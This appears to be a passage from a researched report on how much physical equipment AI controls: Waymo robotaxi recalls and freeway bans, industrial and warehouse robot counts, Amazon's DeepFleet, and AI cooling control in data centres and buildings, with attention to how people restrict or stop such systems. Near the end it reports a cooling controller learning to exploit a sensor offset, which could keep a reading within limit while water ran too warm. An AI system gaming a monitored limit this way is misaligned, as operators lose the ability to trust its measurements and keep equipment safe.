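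The case suggests a limit to the onboard check. The software can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. When it requests help because it can't interpret a scene, it is much harder for the software to reject a wrong answer. A single case can't show how common such errors are, and the companies have not released the figures that would.

### Regulators and police

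In California, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Public Utilities Commission have authority over driverless taxis. *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that city officials have no such authority and that some resent this. The DMV decides where the cars may drive. In November 2025 it extended Waymo's area to the whole San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo still needed the commission's approval to carry passengers in San Diego.

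At the federal level, NHTSA can order a recall, but it does not approve each software release before a company installs it.

Police officers can stop a driverless car, but they have had little power over the company behind it. Land Line's *Driverless vehicle dodges ticket* (2025) describes how officers in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket, because there was no driver to receive one. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a reposted news article, reports that the DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026 that let police cite the company for its cars' violations and let the department restrict part of a service without suspending all of it.

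### The freeway restrictions of 2026

The DMV's first prominent use of this power concerned freeway driving. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo later told NHTSA that its safety committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars responded to closures.

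Despite the improvements, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction on 18 May. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, told CBS News that his car sped through a construction zone with police chasing it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The car eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. The recall filing shows that Waymo had already imposed limits in April, though press reports usually call the May restriction the year's first pause.

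Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June and filed it on 17 June. It blamed software that sometimes failed to recognise construction zones and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo installed new software on the affected cars between 16 and 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also let its remote assistants do more if a car entered a zone anyway.

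Sources differ on when Waymo resumed freeway driving. Waymo told NHTSA that it resumed on 25 June, but Freedom Bunker says the cars returned to freeways in Phoenix on 29 July. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, wrote on 30 July that the cars would be back on Bay Area freeways within days. The June restart may not have included paying passengers.

The same problem returned in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, citing the later recall filing. These probably include three cars entering a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A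 Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. The highway patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

Also on 6 November, Waymo changed where its cars could operate to keep them away from freeway closures. Three days later, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

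On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order has no end date. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return. The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo said it had also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Waymo kept running its service on surface streets and testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

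Waymo filed its two fleet-wide recalls on 19 November. One concerned the closed lanes. Waymo had no software fix ready for these, so it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. The other followed a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic. The car stopped when an officer signalled, but passing traffic then hid the officer from view, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. The Straits Times reports that on 6 November, before filing the recall, Waymo finished updating its cars to prevent this.

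### How quickly people withdrew authority

These events, together with an earlier recall over flooded roads, allow a rough comparison of response times.

| Event | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| A car entered a flooded lane in San Antonio on 20 April | Waymo limited driving in bad weather across about 3,800 cars | Same day |
| Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving | 1 day |
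| Three cars entered closed lanes on 5 November | The DMV barred driverless cars from California freeways | 6 days |
| Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May | Waymo finished installing new software | 6 weeks |
| A car lost sight of a police officer and crashed on 8 May | Waymo finished installing new software | 6 months |

The date of the San Antonio incident comes from Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026), and the date of the restriction comes from NHTSA.

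Waymo could restrict its cars much faster than it could repair their software. It owns the fleet and can remotely change which roads the cars may use. A repair takes longer because engineers have to find the cause, write and test a fix, and install it without introducing new faults.

A quick restriction may also be too narrow. The 6 November limits did not prevent the 9 November incursions, and in May Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets. Stopping all freeway trips was more reliable because it did not depend on knowing in advance which lanes would be closed.

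The DMV's order relied on Waymo's cooperation. The department can withdraw legal permission, but Waymo had to keep the cars off the freeway. Officers on the road had to use their own vehicles as barriers. The response times in the table therefore come from cases where the company complied and its software accepted new limits. They don't show how quickly anyone could stop a fleet if an intruder or a misaligned controller prevented the company from changing those limits.

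### Faults that every car shares

Across the two sets of freeway incidents, Waymo's cars entered closed zones 24 times, 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn. If the Burlingame cars are among the eight that Waymo counted up to 6 November, 18 of the 24 entries happened on four days. Human drivers also misread cones, and one may follow another into a closed lane. But they differ in experience and attention, so most would usually notice the closure. Waymo's cars interpret a confusing layout with the same software, so they are likely to make the same mistake.

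The fault also seems to affect Waymo's newer driving system. The June recall covered only cars with the fifth-generation system, but AutoSpies reports that the November recalls covered both the fifth and sixth generations. It isn't clear how many of the autumn incidents involved the sixth.

Shared software also lets one correction reach every car, which would be impossible with thousands of human drivers, but every car then depends on that correction working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing and its stop arm was still out. All the affected cars had received updated software by the time Waymo filed the report in December 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, because most of the violations it was examining had happened after the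 update.

### When many cars stop at once

A fleet can also cause trouble by being too cautious. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to much of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped in the street, some in intersections, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained afterwards that its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm this. Assistants can usually answer quickly because few lights fail in an ordinary week, but during the power cut many cars sent requests at about the same time, which delayed the answers and left cars waiting. Waymo said that its cars had still successfully crossed thousands of intersections with dead lights, and that it would change the software so that cars proceed more decisively in a widespread outage.

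Based on the February staffing figures, such a queue could form if one car in ten requested help at the same moment. About 70 assistants would receive 300 requests, so more than three-quarters of those cars would have to wait, even if every assistant was free and answered immediately.

Waiting for confirmation at a broken traffic light is a sensible precaution for one car, but hundreds of cars doing it can obstruct buses and fire engines. Remote assistance is therefore weakest in citywide emergencies, when more cars need help and blocked streets do the most harm. A planned suspension, such as the one for the November storms, is less disruptive because the company can clear cars from the road before they get stuck.

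### Crash rates

Waymo's reported crash rates are low despite these incidents. Through June 2026, Waymo reports 0.01 crashes involving a serious injury or death per million rider-only miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates are 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. Both comparisons include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

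Waymo did this analysis itself and developed much of the method behind the human benchmark. Outsiders can check a good deal of the analysis, because the company uses crash reports it must file with NHTSA and publishes a list of the ones it counted. The benchmark comes from police records for the same areas, weighted toward the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes in 271.3 million miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles, though even the top of that range is far below the human rate of 0.21. The count could rise, however, because Waymo leaves a crash's severity as "unknown" if it has not yet obtained the police report.

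There is less evidence about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average driving would lead to only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. A difference of one or two from that number could easily be luck.

The benchmark also excludes freeways, so it cannot show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on them. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so any freeway miles in Waymo's total would make its crash rate look better against the benchmark.

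A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. Waymo says none of its cars' 11 entries into closed lanes in October and November caused a collision, but the DMV still judged the cars a hazard to construction workers. One car striking a road crew could injure several people, and the low crash rate on ordinary streets is weak evidence of how likely that is.

Past crash rates also predict future ones less reliably for a fleet with shared software than for human drivers. Millions of people do not all change how they drive overnight, so their crash rate last year is a fairly good guide to next month's. Waymo can update thousands of cars within two weeks, and a serious fault in one update could raise the crash rate across the fleet before the published figures showed any change.

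## How many factory and warehouse robots are there, and does AI direct them?

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, estimates that factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, about 500 for every driverless taxi. Most are arms that weld, paint, assemble or carry parts. Unlike a driverless taxi, an industrial robot can work for years without a trained neural network, and the IFR does not record which robots use one.

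### The IFR's latest figures

According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a press release of 24 September 2026, the number of robots in use in factories worldwide rose by 9% in 2025. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, up 11%. Sözcü's *Dünyada fabrikalarda çalışan robot sayısı rekor kırdı*, a Turkish newspaper report on the same data, gives more precise figures: 5.08 million in use and 603,000 installed.

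China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total. The United States came second with almost 38,500. According to IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025), China had more than 2 million robots in use in 2024, over 40% of the world's stock.

The IFR also publishes robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) puts the world average at 152, or one robot for every 66 workers. South Korea has 1,066, Singapore 873 and Germany 469. Density suggests how much a country's factories would lose if their robots stopped, but it can also rise when a factory dismisses workers. The IFR revises density more than its other data because employment figures often arrive late.

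### What counts as an industrial robot

The IFR largely follows the definition of an industrial robot in ISO 8373, a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization. The standard describes an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes", for use in industrial automation. The robot may be fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform.

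Müller (2025) explains the terms in *World Robotics 2025*. A manipulator is a set of segments that turn or slide relative to one another, like the parts of an arm. "Automatically controlled" means the robot follows a task program, a set of instructions for its movements and other functions. "Reprogrammable" means someone can change those instructions without altering the machinery.

A robot that welds car doors might have a program that lists 12 positions. At each one, the arm stops, closes the welding gun, opens it and moves on. It does the same for every door. If a door arrives five centimetres out of place and the robot has no sensor to detect this, it welds in the wrong place. The robot still meets the definition, which requires it to be programmable but does not require it to learn or have a camera.

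A robot with a learned controller can also meet the definition. Its task program may use a trained network to locate the door before moving the arm. The IFR counts both kinds of robot in the same way.

The IFR's definition also excludes remotely operated arms, equipment built only to load a particular machine tool, and automated storage and retrieval systems. A factory could therefore use a learned controller to run a large automated storage system without adding to the robot count.

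### How the IFR estimates the stock

Nobody counts the world's working robots one by one. Japan's robot association calculates the number for Japan. For other countries, the IFR adds up the installations of the past 12 years, on the assumption that every robot works for exactly that long and then leaves service at once:

operational stock = installations this year + installations in the 11 years before

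The IFR gave a stock of 4,664,000 robots for 2024. Adding the 603,000 installed in 2025 gives 5,267,000. The published stock for 2025 is about 5,080,000, so roughly 187,000 robots dropped out of the estimate, though some of them are probably still in use. That is close to the 178,000 or so sold in 2013, which had just passed the 12-year limit. Rounding, revisions and Japan's separate calculation could account for the gap between the two numbers.

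Müller gives reasons why the assumed 12-year lifespan could be too short or too long. A pilot study with major manufacturers in 2000 suggested the average might be closer to 15 years. Under German tax rules, owners write robots off after five or six years, although they often keep equipment longer. Low-cost robots, which have become more common recently, may last less than five years.

A 15-year life would add about half a million robots, bringing the total to 5.6 million. If every robot lasted only five years, the total would be about 2.8 million. The five-year assumption is extreme, because the cheap robots are a recent addition and most of the stock is sturdier. The true number is therefore probably much nearer to 5 million than to 2.8 million, but the estimate becomes less reliable each year as the share of cheap robots grows.

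Some suppliers also report shipments instead of installations. A shipped robot may spend months in a warehouse or in the workshop of a system integrator, a company that builds robots into complete production lines. The stock includes these robots and any that stand idle on a factory floor.

### Robots that move goods

Most warehouse robots appear in a different set of statistics. The IFR classifies a wheeled robot without an arm as a service robot, even if it works in a factory. If a wheeled robot has an arm, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the vehicle as a service robot, so adding the two sets of figures would count some machines twice.

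IFR's 30 September 2026 release, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, reports sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. Sales of full-size humanoids were much smaller, at about 7,000.

These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry. It had invited more than 900 companies to take part in the previous edition, according to *World Robotics 2025*, the companion volume on service robots (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025). The total is therefore best read as a minimum. It also counts a year's sales, not robots at work, so it can't be compared directly with the 5 million industrial robots.

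Another difficulty is the distinction between a mobile robot and an automated guided vehicle. A guided vehicle follows a fixed path indicated by markers or outside commands. Müller and colleagues class it as a "robotic device" because it lacks the autonomy to choose its own path. A mobile robot can choose its path, but it doesn't need machine learning to do so. It can use a search algorithm from 1968 to find the shortest route across a stored map.

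The service robot figures exclude passenger vehicles, military machines and most drones, so they barely overlap with counts of driverless taxis and drones. They include consumer robots as a separate category. Suppliers sold almost 34.2 million of those in 2025, nearly seven times the world's stock of industrial robots. Most do household jobs such as vacuuming, and some use trained networks to recognise cables and shoes. If a count of AI-run machines included them, they would outnumber everything else in it, though very few could hurt anyone.

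### How many robots use a learned controller?

The IFR classifies industrial robots by mechanical structure, customer industry and application, such as spot welding or palletising. None of these published classes shows what kind of software controls the robot. The IFR is the organisation best placed to count learned controllers, because it collects data from nearly all industrial robot suppliers. Without such a count, any percentage of the 5 million described as "AI-powered" must come from another source.

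The age of the robots in use gives a rough upper limit on how many have the most advanced kind of control, vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025) describes these models as having "recently" gained attention. Robots installed from 2023 to 2025 make up about a third of the total, and the older two-thirds almost certainly left the factory without such a model. Most of the newer robots probably did too, since a manufacturer that wants the same weld 1,000 times a day has little reason to replace a program that already does it.

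This limit does not apply to simpler uses of machine learning, because an owner can add a camera and a trained vision program to an old robot arm. Learned software for industrial robots mostly does one of three jobs.

The most established use of AI in these robots is vision. To pick metal brackets from a jumbled bin, for example, a trained network finds an uncovered bracket in a camera image and calculates its position and angle. The task program then sends the arm to those coordinates, and a conventional controller turns the joints. Many older vision systems use rules written by engineers instead of a trained network, comparing the edges in an image with a stored outline.

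A trained model can also choose how to grasp an object. In 2023, Amazon's engineers described Robin, a system of robotic arms that lift packages one at a time from a pile. The software generates several possible grips, and a model trained on about 394,000 earlier attempts predicts how likely each is to succeed. The system ranks the grips, checks the best ones for collisions and tries one. Robin was handling up to 5 million packages a day, so a single use of machine learning can affect a lot of physical work without controlling the motors.

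Path planning is the third job, and the one where conventional methods remain strongest. To reach around a machine, a robot arm usually relies on a geometric search for a collision-free route. Trained networks can speed up this search or suggest a route, and some newer systems use a network to generate the whole movement.

The IFR's application classes can suggest where learned software is most useful, but not how many robots use it. Robots that pick and pack are more likely to use it than robots that spot weld, for example, but the packaging and picking class also includes arms that lift identical boxes from the same spot on a conveyor, which don't need it.

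### Amazon's million robots

Amazon has the best-known robot fleet and builds many of the machines itself. In the summer of 2025 it announced that it had deployed its millionth robot and that it had robots at more than 300 sites worldwide. That is an average of more than 3,000 per site, though the sites vary greatly in size.

Amazon's figure of a million robots is a company milestone, like Waymo's round numbers of trips. It may also be cumulative, and if it includes every machine since Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012, some must have worn out. *DeepFleet*, a paper Amazon Robotics published in August 2025, refers to "hundreds of thousands of robots" in its warehouses. This is compatible with the larger figure, because the paper concerns mobile robots and the million also includes robotic arms. Neither source shows how many of the million were moving goods on a given day.

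Amazon's robots also can't simply be added to the IFR's figures. Most of them are low, wheeled vehicles, so they don't qualify as industrial robots. Many drive over a marked floor under central direction, much like guided vehicles, and might not count as robots at all on a strict reading of the IFR's rules. Others, such as Proteus, find their own way among people.

The growth of Amazon's fleet also suggests that the IFR's sample misses many of its robots. Amazon reported 750,000 robots in autumn 2023, so it was adding about 150,000 a year before it reached a million. The IFR's sample included only 117,500 transport and logistics robots for all customers in 2025.

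### How a warehouse coordinates its robots

Amazon does not publish its live planning software, but *DeepFleet* describes the problem the software must solve. On a storage floor, goods sit on movable shelves. A robot drives under a shelf, lifts it, carries it to a workstation where a person or a robotic arm removes an item, and returns it to storage. On a sorting floor, each robot carries one package and ejects it at the right chute with a small conveyor belt.

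A central coordinator first assigns tasks. Suppose two shelves must go to workstations and two robots are free. Robot A is 10 seconds from the first shelf and 20 from the second. Robot B is 12 seconds from the first and 40 from the second. Sending A to its nearest shelf leaves B with the 40-second trip, for a total of 50 seconds. Sending A to the second shelf and B to the first takes a total of 32 seconds. Conventional optimisation programs have solved problems like this since the 1950s, though a real warehouse floor has hundreds of robots and new orders arriving all the time.

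The software then plans routes. It treats the floor as a network of locations, with neighbouring locations joined by links that a robot may drive along. At each step a robot can move forward, turn, load, unload or wait. Finding the shortest route for one robot is easy, but the shortest routes for hundreds of robots will often cross at the same place and time.

A method called conflict-based search first plans a route for each robot as if it were alone. It then looks for two robots that would be in the same place at the same time. It considers two options, barring either the first robot or the second from that place at that time, and plans new routes for each. It repeats this until it finds a set of routes without conflicts. A quicker method, prioritised planning, ranks the robots and plans their routes in that order, each avoiding the routes already planned, but the lowest-ranked robots may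 get poor routes.

Neither method uses machine learning. According to *DeepFleet*, such methods work well with simplified robots but struggle when the plan has to account for how real robots move. Since 2024, researchers have had success using a trained model to suggest promising moves and a conventional search to check them.

Robots also run late, so a good plan isn't enough to keep them apart. In the simulations that Amazon used to test DeepFleet, a robot had to reserve floor space before it moved. To drive forward three places, it had to reserve all three, and it waited if another robot had already reserved one of them.

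Reservations prevent collisions, but they can't prevent every traffic jam. If four robots stand on the corners of a small square, each waiting for the corner that the next one occupies, none of them can move, even though all have followed the rules. The planner has to avoid this kind of deadlock in advance, or detect it and send one robot another way.

The robots also have sensors that can stop them directly when they detect something the planner doesn't know about, such as a dropped box. People normally stay off the fenced part of a storage floor. A worker who had to enter used to mark the area on the system so that the planner would route robots around it. By 2019 Amazon had also introduced a vest that robots can detect from a distance, so that they slow down or change course.

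### How DeepFleet works

DeepFleet is a set of four neural networks that Amazon trained on records of its robots' movements. The records show where each robot was, which way it faced, where it was going and whether it was carrying anything. The networks use a short stretch of this history to predict what the robots will do next.

The four designs differ mainly in how much of the floor they take into account. The robot-centric model predicts each robot's next action from its own recent history and its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. The robot-floor model combines each robot's history with information about the whole floor. The image-floor model treats the floor as a picture in which each location is a pixel, and predicts the next picture as a video model would. The graph-floor model represents the floor as a network of locations and passes information along the connections between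 them.

Three of the designs learn to predict robots' actions, and the robot-centric one does so by imitation alone. Training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ log p(action the robot took)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the robot's actual next action, and the sum covers all robots and moments. If a robot drove forward, the loss is about 0.1 if the model had given that action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it had given it 0.1. The model therefore learns to copy what the existing software made the robots do, including its mistakes. The loss does not reward faster routes.

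Amazon tested the models on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that it had kept out of the training. Each model predicted 60 seconds of movement one step at a time, using each prediction to make the next. The engineers compared the predictions with what the robots had actually done.

| Model | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Average position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
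| Robot-centric | 97 million | about 5 million | 8.7 metres | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | about 700,000 | 16.1 metres | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | about 3 million | 25.0 metres | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | about 2 million | 10.8 metres | 14.2% |

The position error is the average distance between the predicted and real paths, after an adjustment for robots that took the right route slightly early or late. The congestion error concerns the share of travel time that robots lose because others are in the way:

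share lost = (actual travel time − travel time with no interference) ÷ actual travel time

If a trip takes 50 seconds and would have taken 40 on an empty floor, the robot loses 20% of its time to traffic. With an error of 3.4%, the robot-centric model would predict a loss of about 19.3% or 20.7%. The image-floor model would predict about 57%.

The robot-centric model was the most accurate on most measures, although the robot-floor model was better at predicting when robots would load and unload. The small graph-floor model did well for its size. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models also differed in size and training data. Still, the image-floor model did very badly despite being the largest, and its simulated robots sometimes jumped long distances from one second to the next.

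An average error of 8.7 metres is many times the width of a robot, so even the best model could predict overall congestion much better than a particular robot's position a minute later. A planner could use its predictions to decide whether to send more robots into a busy area, but could not rely on them to keep two robots apart.

### Does DeepFleet command the robots?

In the published tests, the DeepFleet models forecast traffic from recorded data, and their outputs moved only simulated robots. The engineers hope to use the models for congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and rescheduling, but were still developing these applications when the paper appeared.

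When Amazon announced its millionth robot, it said that an AI system called DeepFleet would coordinate the fleet and cut the robots' travel time by 10%. It didn't explain in the announcement how it had arrived at that figure. The paper *DeepFleet* doesn't include the figure, or any test in which a model changed a real robot's route. Amazon may have had better evidence from an internal trial, but no outsider can check it.

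The congestion formula helps show how ambitious a 10% cut in travel time would be. If robots lose 20% of their travel time to traffic, saving 10% means eliminating half of all delays. If they lose only 8%, even perfect traffic control would not be enough, and the rest would have to come from shorter trips, for example through better task assignment. Amazon has not published the share of time its robots lose to traffic, so the claim could be true but is unconfirmed.

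Going from forecasting robots' actions to commanding them could be a small technical step. Most of the models already predict actions such as "move forward" or "turn", the same kind of instructions a planner sends. The image-floor model takes about 20 milliseconds per step on a large floor, which Amazon's engineers consider fast enough for live control. However, it is too inaccurate for the job.

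This makes Amazon's fleet the largest uncertainty in counting AI-run warehouse machines. A software update that let a learned model choose the routes could make hundreds of thousands of vehicles AI-run.

### How much authority the AI has

The degree of AI control varies more within a factory or warehouse than between them.

| Machine | What the trained model does | Degree of AI authority |
|---|---|---|
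| Arm that repeats a fixed task program | There is no trained model | None |
| Arm with learned inspection, where a worker decides what to reject | Flags possible defects | Advisory |
| Arm with learned vision or grasping | Chooses where to reach, while a conventional controller moves the joints | Supervisory |
| Arm whose network generates the movements | Sends commands for the joints or the hand | Direct |
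| Warehouse fleet with a conventional planner | There is no trained model in the planning | None |
| DeepFleet in its published tests | Forecasts traffic in a simulation | None |
| Warehouse fleet whose planner uses learned forecasts | Influences routes that conventional software then checks | Supervisory |

The first row probably describes most of the 5 million industrial robots, given their age and the repetitive work many of them do. The learned systems with the clearest record of large-scale use, such as Robin, belong in the third row. They count as AI-run machines because nobody approves each grip, but the network cannot make the arm move faster than its conventional controller allows.

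DeepFleet would have advisory control if its forecasts appeared on a screen for floor managers. If the forecasts went straight into the route planner instead, DeepFleet would have supervisory control, though the managers might not notice the difference.

People can usually stop an industrial arm quickly. Arms normally have an emergency stop button that cuts power to the motors, and many stand behind a fence with a switch that halts them when someone opens the gate. Both work the same way whether the arm is controlled by a fixed program or a neural network. They don't check the quality of the work, so an arm can damage thousands of parts if a faulty model makes it grip them too tightly.

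Stopping a warehouse fleet is more disruptive, because the robots are the only practical way to reach the goods. Staff can halt the robots, but the shelves stay where they are, often packed too closely for a person to walk between them. The fallback is therefore another program that can direct the same robots. A warehouse that replaced its conventional planner with a learned one would need to keep the old one ready to run.

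## How much heating and cooling does AI control?

Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* that heating, ventilation and air conditioning take about 18% of the energy used by the world's homes, businesses and vehicles. Conventional programs run most of this equipment. A learned controller can often take over without new machinery by sending temperature and flow-rate settings to the existing building management system. This makes AI control of buildings hard to see from outside. Waymo has to report its cars when it recalls them, but a landlord generally files no report after changing the software that sets the chilled-water temperature.

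### How a learned controller runs a cooling plant

A large building's cooling plant typically has two loops of water. Chillers cool the first loop, which carries heat out of the rooms, and pass that heat to the second. Cooling towers release it into the outside air. If the towers run harder, they send colder water back to the chillers, which then need less electricity. The best balance depends on the weather, the cooling load and the number of machines running. In the plants that Luo and colleagues studied, the rule-based program handled this trade-off only coarsely. Their learned controller often chose colder tower water, which used more power at the towers but less in total.

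To find such settings, the controller solves this problem:

minimise E(s, a)

subject to a_min ≤ a ≤ a_max and T(s, a) ≤ T_max

Here s is the current set of sensor readings, a is a candidate combination of settings, and E is the energy the plant would use. The first limit keeps each setting within a permitted range. In the second, T is the highest value a monitored quantity, such as the water temperature, would reach. A real plant has many limits of both kinds. Neural networks predict E and T, and the building management system checks the chosen settings.

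The controller can guarantee the first limit, because it knows which settings it is about to send. The second depends on a forecast, which may be wrong. Luo and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design and used the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. The program added this spread to the average prediction before comparing it with the limit. Suppose the water must stay at or below 7.2 °C, and the controller has three candidates with these invented figures:

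| Candidate | Predicted energy | Predicted warmest water | Uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 kWh | 7.1 °C | 0.3 °C | Rejected, because 7.1 + 0.3 exceeds 7.2 |
| B | 52 kWh | 6.9 °C | 0.2 °C | Chosen |
| C | 55 kWh | 6.5 °C | 0.1 °C | Permitted, but uses more energy |

Candidate A would probably have been fine. The controller gives up a small saving to reduce the risk of warm water.

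### Google's data centres

Google's AI lab, DeepMind, developed this approach for data centres, where cooling demand is steadier than in a shopping centre. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a version that only made recommendations. Its neural networks learned from past sensor data to predict the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Other networks forecast temperature and pressure over the next hour, to catch recommendations that would break an operating limit.

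Evans and Gao reported that the system cut cooling energy by 40%, which reduced the site's total overhead by 15%. Overhead is all the energy that does not reach the computers, so cooling must have been roughly three-eighths of it. The company's announcement shows a typical day from a test at one live data centre but does not give the test's length, so the 40% is weak evidence of what the system would save elsewhere or over a year.

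By 2018 the AI's choices took effect without a person entering them. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the operators had found it too much work to carry out the AI's recommendations by hand but still wanted the savings. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the AI was managing cooling at several data centres by itself. A local control system checked and carried out the AI's choices, so this was closer to supervisory control in the sense used here, although Google called it direct control.

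Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, some of which overlap. The program discarded actions it had low confidence in and checked the rest against the operators' limits. The local system then checked them again against its own list. If the AI broke a safety limit anyway, the plant would automatically and gradually switch to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI mode at any time and return to the site's ordinary rules. The local check is especially valuable against a misaligned controller because it does not rely on the AI's forecasts.

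The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Google deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings somewhat. Google measured the improvement against the plant's performance before AI control, so the figure could also include the effect of other equipment changes.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it found no public primary source showing that the system was more than predictive control. However, Luo and colleagues, several of them from DeepMind, describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to Google's. The label makes little difference to a count of AI-run machines, since trained networks chose the settings either way. The number of sites matters more, but Google said only "multiple"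 in its 2018 announcement.

### The trials in two commercial cooling plants

Luo and colleagues published two trials in 2022 that provide stronger evidence than Google's announcements, because each compared the AI with a conventional program in the same plant over the same months. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, and control alternated daily between the AI and a rule-based program from Trane.

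The researchers left out the first two hours after each switch, when the plant might still be responding to the previous controller. They then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Under AI control, energy use was about 9% lower at the university and 13% lower at the commercial complex.

Trane had tuned its rule-based program before the trials, so the AI might save more at an average plant. But the AI saved most in cool weather and at low loads, when the machines had spare capacity and there were more ways to divide the work among them. The trials ran between the cooler and warmer seasons, so savings might be smaller over a full hot summer. The percentages apply only to the cooling plant's share of the buildings' energy use.

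The operators' limits were difficult to write down because facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but nobody had asked them to list every one in advance. Some of the first limits contradicted each other and left the AI with no permitted action. Others prohibited things that the conventional program did, so the team relaxed those limits. The AI kept monitored quantities within its limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional program did.

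Engineers also left one important decision, how many chillers to run, to hand-written rules instead of the networks. Chillers were not to turn on and off more than once every two hours, so this decision required a longer forecast than the other settings, which the networks set.

The controller also learned to work around a badly calibrated sensor. The sensors inside the chillers read about 1 °C higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the limit of 7.2 °C applied. The controller learned to set the chillers to 8.3 °C and still get a reading of 7.2 °C on the shared pipe, which saved energy without breaking the limit. But if the shared sensor had been the inaccurate one, the same behaviour could have kept its reading within the limit while the water was too warm.

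### Field trials in other buildings

Khabbazi and colleagues found 104 papers on field trials of advanced heating and cooling control, covering 52 tests in homes and 154 in commercial buildings. Most used model predictive control, in which a program forecasts how the building will respond over the next few hours, plans a series of actions, carries out the first, then plans again with new measurements.

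Many of these programs are not learned controllers in the narrower sense. Two-thirds of the papers on predictive control used linear models, most of which treat the building like an electrical circuit, with walls as resistors and heavy materials as capacitors. Fitting a few numbers in such a model to data is more like tuning a conventional controller than training a neural network. Only 23 of the 206 tests used reinforcement learning, though some of the predictive controllers used neural networks.

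Another review, *Machine Learning for Energy Management in Buildings* (2025), counts 73 real-world deployments of machine learning. The count includes predictive control and fuzzy logic, a method that can encode an expert's rules using graded categories such as "slightly warm". The review required at least ten citations for all but the newest papers, so it may miss trials that attracted little attention. The buildings, goals and measures varied too much for the reviewers to combine the results statistically.

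In 148 of the 206 tests that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed, the program had supervisory control, meaning that it adjusted setpoints. In the other 58, it directly operated parts such as dampers, valves and compressors. Of the 198 tests with a known length, 82 lasted less than a week and only 59 lasted a month or more.

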